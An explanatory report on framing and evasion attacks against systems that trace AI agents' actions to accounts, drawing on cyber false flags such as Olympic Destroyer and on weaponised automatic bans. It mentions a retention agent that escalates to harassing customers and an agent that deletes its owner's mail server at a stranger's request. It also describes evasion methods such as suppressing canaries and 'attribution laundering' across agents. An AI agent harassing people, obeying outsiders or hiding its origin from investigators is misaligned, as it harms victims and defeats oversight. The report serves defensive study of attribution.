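# False-flag and framing attacks on systems that attribute AI agent behaviour

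## How is an AI agent traced to a company or an account, and what is a framing attack?

Agent attribution means linking an AI agent's actions to the company, customer account or person responsible for them. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can browse websites, write code or send messages as well as answer questions. When an agent does harm, investigators look for markers, which are features of its behaviour or of the records around it that point to an origin. In a framing attack, someone tries to make those markers point to a particular innocent party. Investigators of cyber intrusions have long dealt with planted evidence, and much of the thinking about agents draws on theirs. Agent cases also involve the company that hosts the model, which most older cases did not.

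### The parties and what each can see

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defined agent attribution as a distinct security problem and described five parties to it. The operator builds and deploys the agent and holds an account with a vendor. The vendor hosts the language model and logs the input, output, time, session and account for every call the agent makes to the model. The agent acts on the operator's behalf. The victim, or affected party, receives the harmful messages or unwanted traffic. The authority investigates for the victim and has the standing to make requests to the vendor. It may be a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider.

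One of their examples is a customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations. It finds that messages that make customers feel guilty work, and it escalates to harassment. Suppose a marketing firm runs a similar support-chat agent for several subscription services, and the agent harasses a customer who wants to cancel. She keeps a small website, which the agent reads before writing to her. A furniture shop that has never contacted her runs its own support agent on the same vendor's model.

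The customer has the messages and her website's visitor log, but neither shows which account made the model calls. The vendor has the calls, recorded under the marketing firm's account, but it cannot see what the firm's software did with the model's output or who received it. Chocron and colleagues call this split the observability gap. Because of it, two parties have to pool what they know to attribute the agent's behaviour.

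When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, suffered an intrusion in 2026, it had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor from the attack traffic. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. Chocron and colleagues recount that the attack was attributed only when the two investigations connected.

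Legal requests face the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Law enforcement policy* (2025) requires a request to identify the user account unambiguously and specify a time period, which a victim who has only a folder of abusive messages cannot do. Investigators have sometimes worked backwards from the content instead. Stanford CIS (2025) describes a US warrant from a case in which an undercover agent knew some of the prompts that the administrator of several criminal websites had typed into ChatGPT, but not who the administrator was. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* calls this the first known federal warrant to require a reverse search from prompts to an unknown user. The suspect was a person using a chatbot, but an authority that has an AI agent's messages and no account name is in a similar position.

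All of this assumes a vendor. An operator who runs a model on its own hardware leaves no vendor log to search.

### Which model, which account, which person

Tracing an AI agent involves three separate questions: which model or vendor's service produced the behaviour, which account made the calls, and which person decided on the conduct or started it. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help answer the others.

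Proof that a certain model wrote the harassing messages doesn't distinguish the marketing firm from the furniture shop, since both use that model. Even if the calls came from the marketing firm's account, an employee may have asked for harassment, the agent may have drifted into it unprompted, or an outsider may have been using the firm's credentials.

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin similarly distinguishes between the machine used in an intrusion, the person who pressed the keys and the party ultimately responsible. In one example, a spreadsheet disappears from an employee's computer, and network records show that the computer of his supervisor, Susan, deleted it. If Susan denies deleting it, she may be lying or have forgotten, or someone may have tricked her into it or posed as her. The network records would look the same in each case, so Lin separates apparent responsibility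 from real responsibility. Likewise, he says, an internet address may belong to a computer associated with a named man without showing that he launched the attack.

Even when all the facts about an agent's action are known, it can be unclear who is responsible. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else asked it to. Fault could lie with the person who asked, the agent, the developers of the software framework that gave the agent unrestricted access, or the provider of the model.

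Researchers have proposed ways to link the levels in advance. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) described "identity binding", which authenticates a legal identity and attaches it to an agent or its actions, much as registries connect cars to drivers through number plates. They also note that some existing services can attribute an action only to a pseudonymous internet user, so tracing may stop at an account.

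### The kinds of marker

Markers differ in how much they prove, and the difference depends largely on who is able to write them.

| Marker | Who can write it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | Anyone who sends a request or message | The recipient, but only as a claim |
| Network trace, such as an IP address | Whoever sends traffic through that connection | The receiving site, with help from the network provider |
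| Canary | Anyone who can place content where the agent will read it | The vendor, by searching its logs, or an observer who sees the signal reappear |
| Fingerprint | It arises from the software or model by itself, but an operator can alter it on purpose | Anyone with enough recorded samples to compare |
| Watermark | The holder of the secret key | Usually the holder of the key |
| Log entry | Whoever controls the logging system | Whoever has access to the log |
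| Signed identity | The holder of a private key | Anyone with the matching public key |

**Declared names.** Software that visits a website normally sends a User-Agent string, a line of text that gives its name. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, found that many AI chatbots sent the strings of ordinary browsers. A visitor can also borrow a well-known name. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), researchers tried to count such cases by comparing names with the networks the requests came from. If one network carried more than 90 per cent of a bot's traffic, they treated visits from other networks as likely forgeries. They flagged 381 of 15,132 visits under the name Baiduspider and 33 of 9,103 under Googlebot. The rule would also flag a genuine bot on an unusual network, so these are only suspected forgeries. If the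 harassing agent's visits to the customer's website bore the furniture shop's name, she would learn only what the sender chose to write.

**Network traces.** A sender has less control over its IP address, but the address only identifies a connection, which is often rented. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that addresses on cloud platforms have layers of ownership: the platform lists them as its own, and the agent's provider may then list them again. Other agents run on a user's own computer, so their traffic comes from a home network. The address in the customer's log might lead to the marketing firm or, just as easily, to a cloud company whose servers both firms rent.

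A **canary** is a distinctive signal placed in content so that its later appearance shows where the content went. Seiden and colleagues built 20 websites that gave each visiting scraper different details, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. The details in the chatbots' answers indicated which scraper had fed which chatbot. In the protocol of Chocron and colleagues, an authority puts the signal where the agent will read it, and the vendor searches its session logs for it. For example, the authority could put an unusual reference code in a reply to the harassing agent, and the vendor's search could lead to the marketing firm's account. The match would show that the code reached a session on that account, but it would take a further inference to conclude that the same session produced the harassment. The furniture shop's account would also match if the code had reached one of its sessions.

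In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven browsing agents 1,000 times each on a purpose-built website and compared them with 56 student volunteers. Technical features of the browser were poor at distinguishing agents that shared the same browser fingerprint. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents well, both from humans and from one another. However, Wang and colleagues note that the people behind bots manipulate both kinds of feature to pass as human. Even a perfect match identifies only the product, which more than one company may have bought.

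A **watermark** is a hidden statistical signal, set by a secret key, in a model's text or an agent's choice of actions. Chocron and colleagues note that a text watermark can prove at most which model produced the text. In the harassment case, that proof would clear other vendors' customers but leave the furniture shop and the firm equally suspect.

**Logs.** The vendor's log links model calls to accounts, so the other markers often serve only to find the right entry in it. How far a log can be trusted depends on who could have altered it. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, note that logs built for debugging don't establish who made each entry, whether the entries are in the right order or whether any are missing. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for forensic records of multi-agent systems, includes in its threat model a "colluding recorder", who controls part of the logging and can omit, reorder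 or fabricate entries. If the marketing firm offered its own logs as evidence that the furniture shop was to blame, an investigator would have good reason to trust them less than the vendor's.

**Signed identities.** Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, have drafted an internet standard under which an agent signs its web requests with a private key and gives the web address of the matching public key. A stranger could then no longer pass as the furniture shop's bot by typing its name. But a valid signature proves only that someone holding the key signed the message, not who operates the agent or whether it is benign. They also warn that someone can replay a signed message, within limits set by its expiry time and by which parts of the request the signature covers. A request might therefore carry the shop's genuine signature even though the shop did not send it.

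### Framing, evasion and error

An operator who evades attribution tries to prevent investigators from identifying anyone, while someone who mounts a framing attack tries to make them identify a particular wrong party. The marketing firm evades attribution if it strips identifying signals from what its agent reads, and it frames the furniture shop if it arranges for the evidence to lead there.

Chocron and colleagues tested an adversary that tries to suppress enough of the canary to avoid a match while keeping the agent useful. *HANSARD* describes "attribution laundering", a strategy that spreads a harmful act over redundant agents so that no single one appears to have been necessary. Both are evasion rather than framing, so how often they succeed does not indicate how often an attacker could get a chosen innocent account matched.

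*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes impersonation, in which someone presents another agent's credentials, from repudiation, in which an owner disowns what their own agent did. An investigator hears the same defence in both situations, because a framed company and a guilty one would each say that the agent was not theirs.

Misattribution can also be accidental. One cause is resemblance, as when two agents share a browser or ordinary text happens to contain the features an investigator is searching for. At one setting in the tests by Chocron and colleagues, 1.5 per cent of conversations without a planted canary matched anyway. Another cause is faulty judgement, as when Du and Chen gave language models simulated accidents in which no participant was at fault and asked them to name the culprit. The models named someone in every run, although the prompt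 offered "NONE" as an answer. Sometimes the cause is a malfunction. In June 2026, OpenAI announced on its status page that an issue had caused some accounts to be incorrectly suspended.

Framing can work even when all the evidence is true. Du and Chen show that insiders with valid signing keys can act during an incident so that a rule-abiding participant becomes a real cause of the harm, and every record of the event is accurate. They therefore distinguish involvement, which others can manufacture, from culpability, which in their scheme requires that the participant's own conduct breached a duty. If the furniture shop's agent did pass on an abusive message, that would establish involvement, but not whether the shop was to blame.

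### Who gains, and what the innocent party loses

The culprit has the most obvious motive for a framing attack. If the vendor suspends the furniture shop, the customer's complaint may look resolved while the marketing firm's agent goes on working. A rival of the shop might simply want it suspended. A third motive is to discredit attribution altogether, because one public mistake makes the next accusation easier to deny. Cisco Talos, a security research group, raised this concern about Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics and carried planted evidence.

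The account holder's immediate loss is access to the service. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off the company Belo, and about 60 employees lost a tool they relied on for daily work, along with their conversation histories. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), access returned after 15 hours and the only apparent explanation was a false positive. Nothing suggests that anyone framed Belo, but a framed company would lose the same things.

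Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11 per cent of appeals succeeded, but appeals amounted to only 3.5 per cent of bans, so the success rate cannot serve as an error rate for all bans. The totals also do not separate possible framing from misclassification or a change of mind.

A person who is framed has more to lose than a company that misses a day's work. Under Chocron and colleagues' protocol, the vendor may report matching accounts to the authority for investigation or legal process. Restoring an account afterwards does not undo a police inquiry or make a published name private again.

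## What did Olympic Destroyer and other false flags in cyber operations show?

A false flag is an operation disguised as someone else's. The term comes from naval warfare, according to the security news site The Cipher Brief, because ships raised other nations' flags to shift blame or confuse an enemy. In a computer intrusion, the disguise usually relies on clues that investigators already look for, such as code, a language or an internet address. The most fully documented case is Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics. The US and British governments attribute it to Russian military intelligence, but part of it looked North Korean.

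### The attack and the first suspects

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, attackers launched a wiper, a program that destroys files, inside the networks of the organising committee and one of the Games' IT suppliers. Display monitors and Wi-Fi failed, and the Games' website went down, so visitors couldn't print their tickets. The malware also stopped gates and lifts at ski resorts, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018). *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, records that the organisers had their systems working again within several hours.

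Within days, research teams had variously blamed Russia, China and North Korea. CyberScoop's *Winter Olympics hack shows how advanced groups can fake attribution* adds Iran to the list. Most of these teams had worked from a few samples on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service. Later that month, Cisco Talos examined the clues and found none conclusive.

The North Korean clues pointed to Lazarus, a state-backed hacking group. Olympic Destroyer checked for a file called evtchk.txt, a name very similar to one used by malware in a Bangladesh bank theft that researchers attribute to Lazarus. Olympic Destroyer also overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, which Talos had otherwise seen only in a Lazarus wiper. But the security company BAE Systems had already published both details, so anyone could have copied them.

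The evidence against China was shared code. Intezer Labs found that 18.5 per cent of Olympic Destroyer's code also appeared in a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a Chinese group. That overlap meant little, because the tool was a version of Mimikatz, which anyone can download. Intezer also found a function for generating encryption keys that it had seen before only in code from APT10, another Chinese group. This seemed to be much stronger evidence, but it pointed to the wrong country if the later official attribution is right. Even when a company has seen some code in only one group's malware, another group may have it too, because the company can check only the samples it has collected.

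The evidence against Russia was Olympic Destroyer's resemblance to NotPetya, malware that had hit Ukraine and then much of the world in June 2017. Both programs stole passwords with code from Mimikatz and used the same legitimate Windows tools to spread between computers. Olympic Destroyer also loaded four data structures from a published exploit but never used them. Talos thought the author had probably left them as a trap for analysts, though they might have been left over from an unfinished feature.

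US prosecutors later charged the same military unit with both attacks, so the resemblance to NotPetya was probably a genuine clue, but nobody could have known that from the code alone in February 2018. Recorded Future, another security company, suggested that the attackers might have mixed the overlaps to dilute the evidence. Planted clues do weaken the evidence, because they give investigators a reason to distrust the genuine clues.

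### How Kaspersky exposed the copied header

On 13 February, Kaspersky, a Russian security company, noticed a much stronger link to Lazarus in the Rich header, a short block of data near the start of most Windows programs built with Microsoft's tools. *The devil’s in the Rich header*, an article on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, compares the block to a bill of materials. Each entry gives a tool, its version and the number of items it produced. For example, a program made from three C++ source files has an entry for the C++ compiler with a count of three.

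Together, the header's entries can serve as a fingerprint of the developer's setup. The header in the Olympic Destroyer wiper was identical to one in Lazarus malware, and Kaspersky knew of no other file, clean or malicious, with the same header.

The company's two accounts differ on how far this convinced its researchers. According to the press release, they tentatively concluded that Lazarus was responsible. In the technical article, they recall that the match seemed "too good to be true" and say they suspected a false flag from the beginning. They had access to an infected server at a hotel in Pyeongchang county, and the motives and methods they saw in the attack didn't fit Lazarus. So they checked whether the header fitted the program it was in.

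The header in the Olympic Destroyer wiper did not match the wiper's code. It described a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft toolset, which was true of the Lazarus sample. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it began with a startup routine that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. A genuine header would have listed the 2010 tools. This one omitted them and listed Visual Studio 6 code that was nowhere in the file. Securelist also shows that a near-identical program built with Visual Studio 2010 has a completely different header. The researchers concluded that someone had deliberately copied the header from a Lazarus sample.

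A further sample supported the researchers' conclusion. Someone in France had uploaded it to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack, under the name olymp.exe. This version of the wiper lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutdown, and its Rich header appeared genuine. If its timestamp is accurate, the attackers compiled it at 10.42 GMT, after attacking the hotels. The researchers think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake the header.

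Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky compared the forgery to a criminal leaving someone else's DNA at a crime scene. As far as the company knew, nobody had used this kind of evidence for attribution before. The attackers therefore relied on an analyst finding it and on nobody being able to prove it was forged.

Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against Lazarus, but it didn't identify the culprit. Kaspersky noted that the attackers had used a VPN service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had used before. It still called the attribution an open question.

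### The charges against Russian military intelligence

That February, The Washington Post reported that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had carried out the attack and tried to make it look North Korean. Its sources were two unnamed US intelligence officials. The Post also reported that the GRU had used North Korean IP addresses, but security researchers told CyberScoop they were unfamiliar with this evidence.

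The attribution became official in October 2020, when a US grand jury charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) alleges that the conspirators analysed Lazarus malware in the months before the attack so that they could imitate it.

Most of the other allegations about the Olympics form a timeline of the attack. The attackers began preparing the malware attack on 4 December 2017, the day before the International Olympic Committee suspended Russia's Olympic committee over doping. By 21 December they had begun breaking into an IT supplier's network. In early February, one officer created email accounts through infrastructure also used in the malware attack, and sent a phishing email from one of them to the Games' timekeeping company. The attackers launched the wiper against the IT supplier at 7.42 p.m. Korean time (10.42 GMT), the same minute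 as the timestamp on the sample with the genuine header. Shortly afterwards they logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news of the attack.

The indictment does not explain how investigators learned any of this, but the acknowledgements in the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) give some idea. They list Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter, the British intelligence services, several other governments and numerous victims. Some of the phishing emails came from Gmail accounts, for which Google would have had records. Such records probably did more than the malware to identify the officers, but outsiders cannot check this. The department also notes that the charges are merely accusations.

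British officials published their own attribution on the day the charges became public. *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) says that the same unit was "almost certainly" responsible and that it had posed as Chinese as well as North Korean hackers, but it doesn't include the underlying evidence either. It lists Sandworm among the unit's other names but not Sofacy, so Kaspersky's tentative lead pointed to the right country but apparently the wrong group.

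### Clues that are cheap to copy

Attackers had been planting false clues for years before the Olympics. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016) lists the evidence that analysts rely on and gives examples of groups that had tampered with it.

| Evidence | What analysts infer from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
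| Compile times | Working hours, and so a time zone | Developers can easily alter them |
| Language, file paths and document metadata | The author's language or username | Attackers can insert foreign words or reuse a stolen document |
| Servers and IP addresses | A location, or a link to earlier attacks | Attackers can send traffic through hacked machines |
| Malware families | The group that owns the malware | Groups share tools, developers move on and source code leaks |
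| Reused code, passwords and exploits | A common developer | Code may come from a public source, and a dealer may sell one exploit twice |
| Choice of targets | The sponsor's interests | Several groups may want the same target, and a mercenary group may show no pattern |

They considered the choice of targets harder to fake than most of the others, because it depends on real conflicts and interests that an attacker can't easily change.

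One of their examples is Cloud Atlas, a group that mainly attacked Russian government and diplomatic targets and was probably Russian-speaking. Its malware for BlackBerry phones contained Arabic text and the phrase "God_Save_The_Queen", and the Android version contained Hindi characters. Its internet traffic appeared to come mainly from South Korea, but most of the addresses belonged to hacked home routers. When researchers ran its malware to obtain the next stage, the group sometimes seems to have recognised them and instead sent an unrelated program of a kind associated with China.

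Analysts linked Cloud Atlas to an earlier group, Red October, because the two had similar targets, nearly identical bait documents and almost the same compression code. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade allow that some of the stray words may have come from borrowed code rather than an attempt to deceive.

The US security company Mandiant found a similar mixture in the work of a Chinese espionage group it calls UNC215, which attacked Israeli organisations from 2019. Mandiant's *UNC215* (2021) describes several clues pointing to Iran. Some of the malware's settings had Farsi names, but these seemed to be machine translations that native speakers would rarely use. A document sent to a suspected Turkish government target contained file paths with the username "Iran". The group also used an Iranian tool for controlling hacked web servers, a few weeks after someone leaked the tool's code on Telegram.

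UNC215 reused files, servers and security certificates from one victim to the next, which made its intrusions easier to connect. Mandiant concludes only that the Iranian clues "may have been intended to mislead analysts".

Most of the planted clues in these cases were small details that the attackers could add without changing their methods, such as a few words, a file path or a block of header data. Investigators exposed these clues by comparing them with something the attackers had neglected to change. Similarly, if the marketing firm's harassing agent used the furniture shop's name, an investigator could check whether the rest of its behaviour fitted the shop.

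### Cover stories and hijacked servers

Some attackers have relied more on a cover story than on forged code. According to The Cipher Brief, hackers attacked the French broadcaster TV5Monde in April 2015 and damaged its internet-connected equipment. They called themselves the CyberCaliphate and posed as Islamic State supporters, but investigators later linked the attack to Russian hackers.

NotPetya looked like criminal ransomware. It displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, but according to a US Department of Justice indictment, the attackers could not recover the files of anyone who paid. This kind of disguise directs suspicion towards criminals in general, so it is closer to evasion than to framing.

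Turla, a group that the British authorities suspect is based in Russia, used an Iranian hacking group's tools and servers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described this in an advisory, *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), and its American partner, the NSA, published a matching one (2019). Turla broke into the Iranian group's systems and took passwords, lists of victims and the code needed to build the group's tools. It sent its own malware to targets through the Iranians' control servers and scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for Iranian backdoors that it could use. The Iranian developers almost certainly did not know that Turla was using their tools.

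An investigator at one of these victims might have found real Iranian malware and traffic from a real Iranian server. The test that exposed the Rich header would not have helped, because this evidence was genuine. The agencies worked out what had happened from the pattern of connections. On some victims' computers, the malware was installed from an address associated with Iranian groups, and Turla's infrastructure connected to it later. Turla's scanning for backdoors also indicated that it did not fully know where the Iranians had placed them.

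Both advisories say Turla's aim was to get into more networks, and neither calls the operation a false flag. An investigator could still blame Iran. Similarly, if an outsider runs a harmful agent on a customer's stolen credentials, an investigator could blame the customer.

### How long the corrections took

Four weeks after the attack, Kaspersky announced that the Olympic Destroyer header was forged. The official attribution to the GRU took 32 months. NotPetya struck in June 2017, and the British government named the GRU as responsible less than eight months later, in February 2018.

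The NCSC published advisories in November 2017 and January 2018 about Neuron and Nautilus, two tools that Turla used. In October 2019, it announced that both tools were very likely Iranian. It had been right that Turla used them, but anyone who had meanwhile treated the tools as a sign of Turla might have blamed Turla for Iranian break-ins.

Some cases remain unsolved for much longer. Wild Neutron, a group that broke into Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter, was active by 2011. In 2016, Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade still could not tell who was behind it. Its malware contained Romanian and Russian words, and its victims, who included law firms, healthcare companies and Bitcoin businesses, had no obvious interest in common.

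These intervals end at the date of publication, but governments may know who was responsible much sooner. US officials told journalists that the GRU was behind the Olympic attack in the same month it happened. Talos notes that organisations with intercepted communications or human informants may be the least likely to share what they know, because publishing it could reveal how they got it.

### Do false flags defeat attribution?

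After Olympic Destroyer, Talos researchers wrote that analysts rarely have enough evidence to secure a conviction in court, and that malware authors who plant several false clues make it even harder to attribute an attack from samples alone. They expected more attackers to adopt the technique and did not expect attribution to get easier.

The Cipher Brief instead suggests that a false flag may be meant to make the public doubt the attribution, which weakens the political will to respond. The aim isn't necessarily to deceive intelligence services, since they can use information beyond the technical traces of an attack. In *Russian Hacker False Flags Work—Even After They're Exposed* (2018), WIRED journalist Andy Greenberg likewise held that the tactic can succeed after investigators have seen through it.

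The Olympic case supports both views, because they concern different investigators. Companies that had only a few malware samples blamed as many as four countries. US intelligence officials, who presumably had other sources, named the GRU within weeks. The claim that false flags make attribution nearly impossible is therefore too strong, at least for a large state willing to spend years on a case, but it is close to true for an investigator who has only the malware.

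The known cases are a biased sample, so they are weak evidence that false flags rarely deceive large states. As The Cipher Brief points out in another article, a false flag that succeeds in framing someone will not look like a false flag. We know about the false flags in the Olympic Destroyer, UNC215 and Turla cases because investigators saw through them. Nobody knows how many other operations are still attributed to the wrong actor. John Hultquist of Mandiant made a similar point to CyberScoop about the UNC215 findings, warning that "there may come a day when these things fool us".

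The harm from a wrong attribution depends on what the investigator does next. Klimburg, an analyst interviewed by Coda Story, thought the agencies had published the Turla findings mainly to discourage false flags, which become dangerous if a state retaliates against the wrong adversary. In Securelist's *Wave your false flags!*, a summary of their 2016 paper, Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade argue that governments need the most precise attribution because sanctions or counterattacks may follow. They doubt that a private company needs as much precision, since it can often defend itself without knowing who attacked it.

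A vendor investigating a harmful AI agent must decide which account was responsible before it can suspend one. As a private company, it lacks an intelligence agency's informants and intercepted communications. It does have its own logs, whereas the researchers who blamed North Korea or China for Olympic Destroyer in February 2018 had little more than the malware.

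## How have automatic penalties been turned against innocent users?

Many online services automatically penalise an account or file when their software finds a marker on it, such as a piece of text or a burst of fake clicks. They don't first check whether the marker fits the other evidence, as the analysts who studied Olympic Destroyer could. Anyone who can plant the marker on someone else may therefore be able to get them punished. Hackers have done this to video game players, and unknown attackers have used a similar trick to get legitimate software blocked.

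### Bans for text that someone else sent

Online games use anti-cheat programs to catch players who run forbidden software, such as tools that aim automatically. One of these programs, PunkBuster, searches the memory of a player's computer for text from known cheats. In March 2008, hackers posted some of that text in a busy chat channel, and PunkBuster banned players whose chat programs had received it. Its developer, Even Balance, confirmed the flaw two days later.

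Ricochet, the anti-cheat system in Call of Duty, had a similar flaw in 2024. PC Gamer's *'I had my fun' says hacker who used Call of Duty anti-cheat* reports that a hacker known as Vizor discovered that Ricochet permanently banned players if certain phrases appeared in memory, whatever the context. Anyone who could message a player could therefore get them banned by sending one of those phrases. Vizor automated the process and kept getting players banned even while on holiday.

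The bans stopped after another hacker publicised the method and Activision, the game's publisher, disabled it. Activision said it had restored a "small number" of accounts, though some players replied that they were still locked out. Vizor claimed "thousands upon thousands" of victims. The true figure is uncertain because Activision had a reason to play it down and Vizor had a reason to exaggerate it. Vizor also said the bans could have gone unnoticed for years if the targets were random players and "no one famous". According to the games site Hitmarker, the alleged victims included several content creators.

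### Forged entries on a shared ban list

Some game servers send their PunkBuster logs to outside organisations, which compile shared ban lists. In January 2012, an anonymous attacker boasted of having "framed" more than 150 Battlefield 3 players through one of these lists, GGC-Stream. Kotaku reported the boast and many complaints from players. According to Gameranx, a forged ban on one member server could spread to thousands of others.

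These players had nothing suspicious on their computers, because the attacker had falsified the record. *Streaming Security*, a statement from PBBans, which operates another ban list, explains that the forger needed full control of a game server, which is more access than sending a chat message requires.

Electronic Arts, the game's publisher, said that it and the outside services had removed the faulty bans and improved their protection against new ones. Even Balance's founder, Tony Ray, stressed that the attack was on a third party that used PunkBuster, in a statement quoted in TechPowerUp's *Hackers Banning Innocent Battlefield 3 Players* (2012). He suggested that affected players try other servers for a while.

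PBBans had already tightened its rules after a wave of fake bans in 2008. It approved each new server by hand and refused servers run from people's homes. It also published the log entry behind each ban so players could contest the ban. If a player appealed against a ban that PunkBuster had apparently triggered, PBBans sent them to Even Balance and lifted the ban if Even Balance had no record of the violation. PBBans accepted that this would sometimes "let a cheater go free".

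Checking a second record works well against a forged log, since the forger would have to falsify Even Balance's records too. But it would not have cleared the players in the March 2008 chat attack, because PunkBuster really had found the text on their computers.

### Clean files that looked like malware

In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program began to quarantine harmless printer code. Dennis Batchelder, who directed the company's malware research, told Reuters that he needed about six hours to work out why. Someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the printer file. Microsoft had classed the altered copy as malicious, and the program also blocked the original because it looked so similar.

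*Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (2013), a summary of a Microsoft conference talk, apparently describes the same incident. It says the attackers had fed Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of crafted files the day before, and the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours. Over the following months, Batchelder's team found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look bad. He told his staff not to look for the culprit, because he thought the real problem was that the industry's systems relied on trust.

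Antivirus companies shared samples and often adopted one another's verdicts, so a mistake at one company could spread to others. Kaspersky demonstrated this in 2010 by telling VirusTotal that 10 harmless files were malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had flagged them.

In August 2015, Reuters reported a much more serious allegation. Two anonymous former employees said Kaspersky had spent more than 10 years secretly tricking rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging important files, partly to punish companies that copied its work. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said the 2010 test was a one-time experiment that it had made public, and that it had itself been a victim of doctored files in 2012.

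Two weeks later, Reuters described 2009 emails in which the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, appeared to say he wanted to "smack" AVG with false detections. Kaspersky Lab replied that the emails might not be genuine. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that Dr.Web and Kaspersky Lab had both tested whether rivals copied detections blindly. His account is evidence of experiments, which Kaspersky had already acknowledged, but not of a secret campaign. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and nobody has publicly established who was responsible for it.

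Antivirus companies nonetheless became less willing to accept a competitor's verdict, and AVG set up filters for doctored samples. The underlying weakness was harder to remove. *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016) showed that outsiders could still plant malware markers in harmless data and make a virus scanner delete a user's emails or browser cookies.

### Fake clicks on a website's advertisements

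Google's AdSense programme pays website owners ("publishers") to display advertisements. Some publishers cheat by clicking on their own advertisements or having bots do it, so Google penalises accounts with high levels of "invalid traffic", meaning clicks and views that don't come from genuine interest. But a publisher's enemy can send bots to the website just as easily, which could get an innocent publisher penalised.

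A suspension for invalid traffic can be expensive for a publisher. Writing for Google in *Understanding account suspensions due to invalid traffic*, Chang (2017) said that a suspension usually lasted 30 days and covered all of a publisher's websites, apps and YouTube channels. Google also deducted revenue and, where possible, returned it to advertisers. At the time, publishers could not appeal against a suspension, but they could appeal if Google disabled their account altogether.

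In 2020, extortionists tried to exploit this. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2020), they emailed publishers demanding $5,000 in bitcoin and threatened otherwise to flood their ads with bot traffic until Google suspended them. One recipient thought the threat was probably empty, but found that his invalid traffic had risen substantially over the previous month. The article does not report that Google suspended him. The scheme could make money even if the attackers sent no bots, as long as publishers believed Google would blame them for the traffic.

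Search Engine Roundtable's *DigitalPoint Banned From Google AdSense. But Why?* (2010) reports a claim by Shawn Hogan, who owned the web forum DigitalPoint, that Google banned him from AdSense because other people had put his AdSense code on their websites. At Google's suggestion, he had recently begun using a setting that restricts which sites may use a publisher's code. Google did not confirm the reason for the ban, so this is only Hogan's account.

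Google told Krebs that sabotage is "extremely rare in practice" and that its enforcement systems take possible sabotage into account. Google (2011) had earlier said that sabotage made up a small fraction of invalid activity, and that an employee examined each account its system flagged. Google has far more data than anyone else, but, as with false flags, it can count only the sabotage it recognises. Chang's post, for example, divided publishers with invalid traffic into those who caused it by accident and those who broke the rules on purpose. This left out publishers whose invalid traffic was sent by an enemy.

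Google's *What is sabotage and how to prevent it*, a help page still online in 2026, acknowledges that a third party may create invalid activity without the publisher's knowledge. It offers a way to report sabotage and directs publishers with closed accounts to further help. It also says the validity of the activity is "ultimately" the publisher's responsibility, even though a publisher has little control over who visits a public website.

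### Apple's NeuralHash

Researchers have studied the risk of planted matches most closely in NeuralHash, an image-matching algorithm that Apple unveiled in 2021. Apple wanted to use it to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that people uploaded to iCloud. NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which converts an image into a short string of bits. Resized or cropped copies of an image should produce the same string, and unrelated images should produce different ones.

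Apple (2021) described the design of its system for detecting child abuse images in a review of possible threats. A user's device would compare each photo's hash with an encrypted list derived from the databases of child safety organisations. The device would not have access to the result, and Apple's servers could not read any matches until an account had about 30 of them. Apple would then see low-resolution versions of the matching photos. If its reviewers confirmed that the photos showed child abuse, Apple would disable the account and report the user to a child safety organisation that works with the police.

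Apple chose the threshold to deal with accidental matches. In a test on 100 million ordinary photos, NeuralHash produced three false matches. For safety, Apple assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher, and set a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, someone with a million photos would have one false match on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be about e⁻¹/30!, or 1.4 × 10⁻³³.

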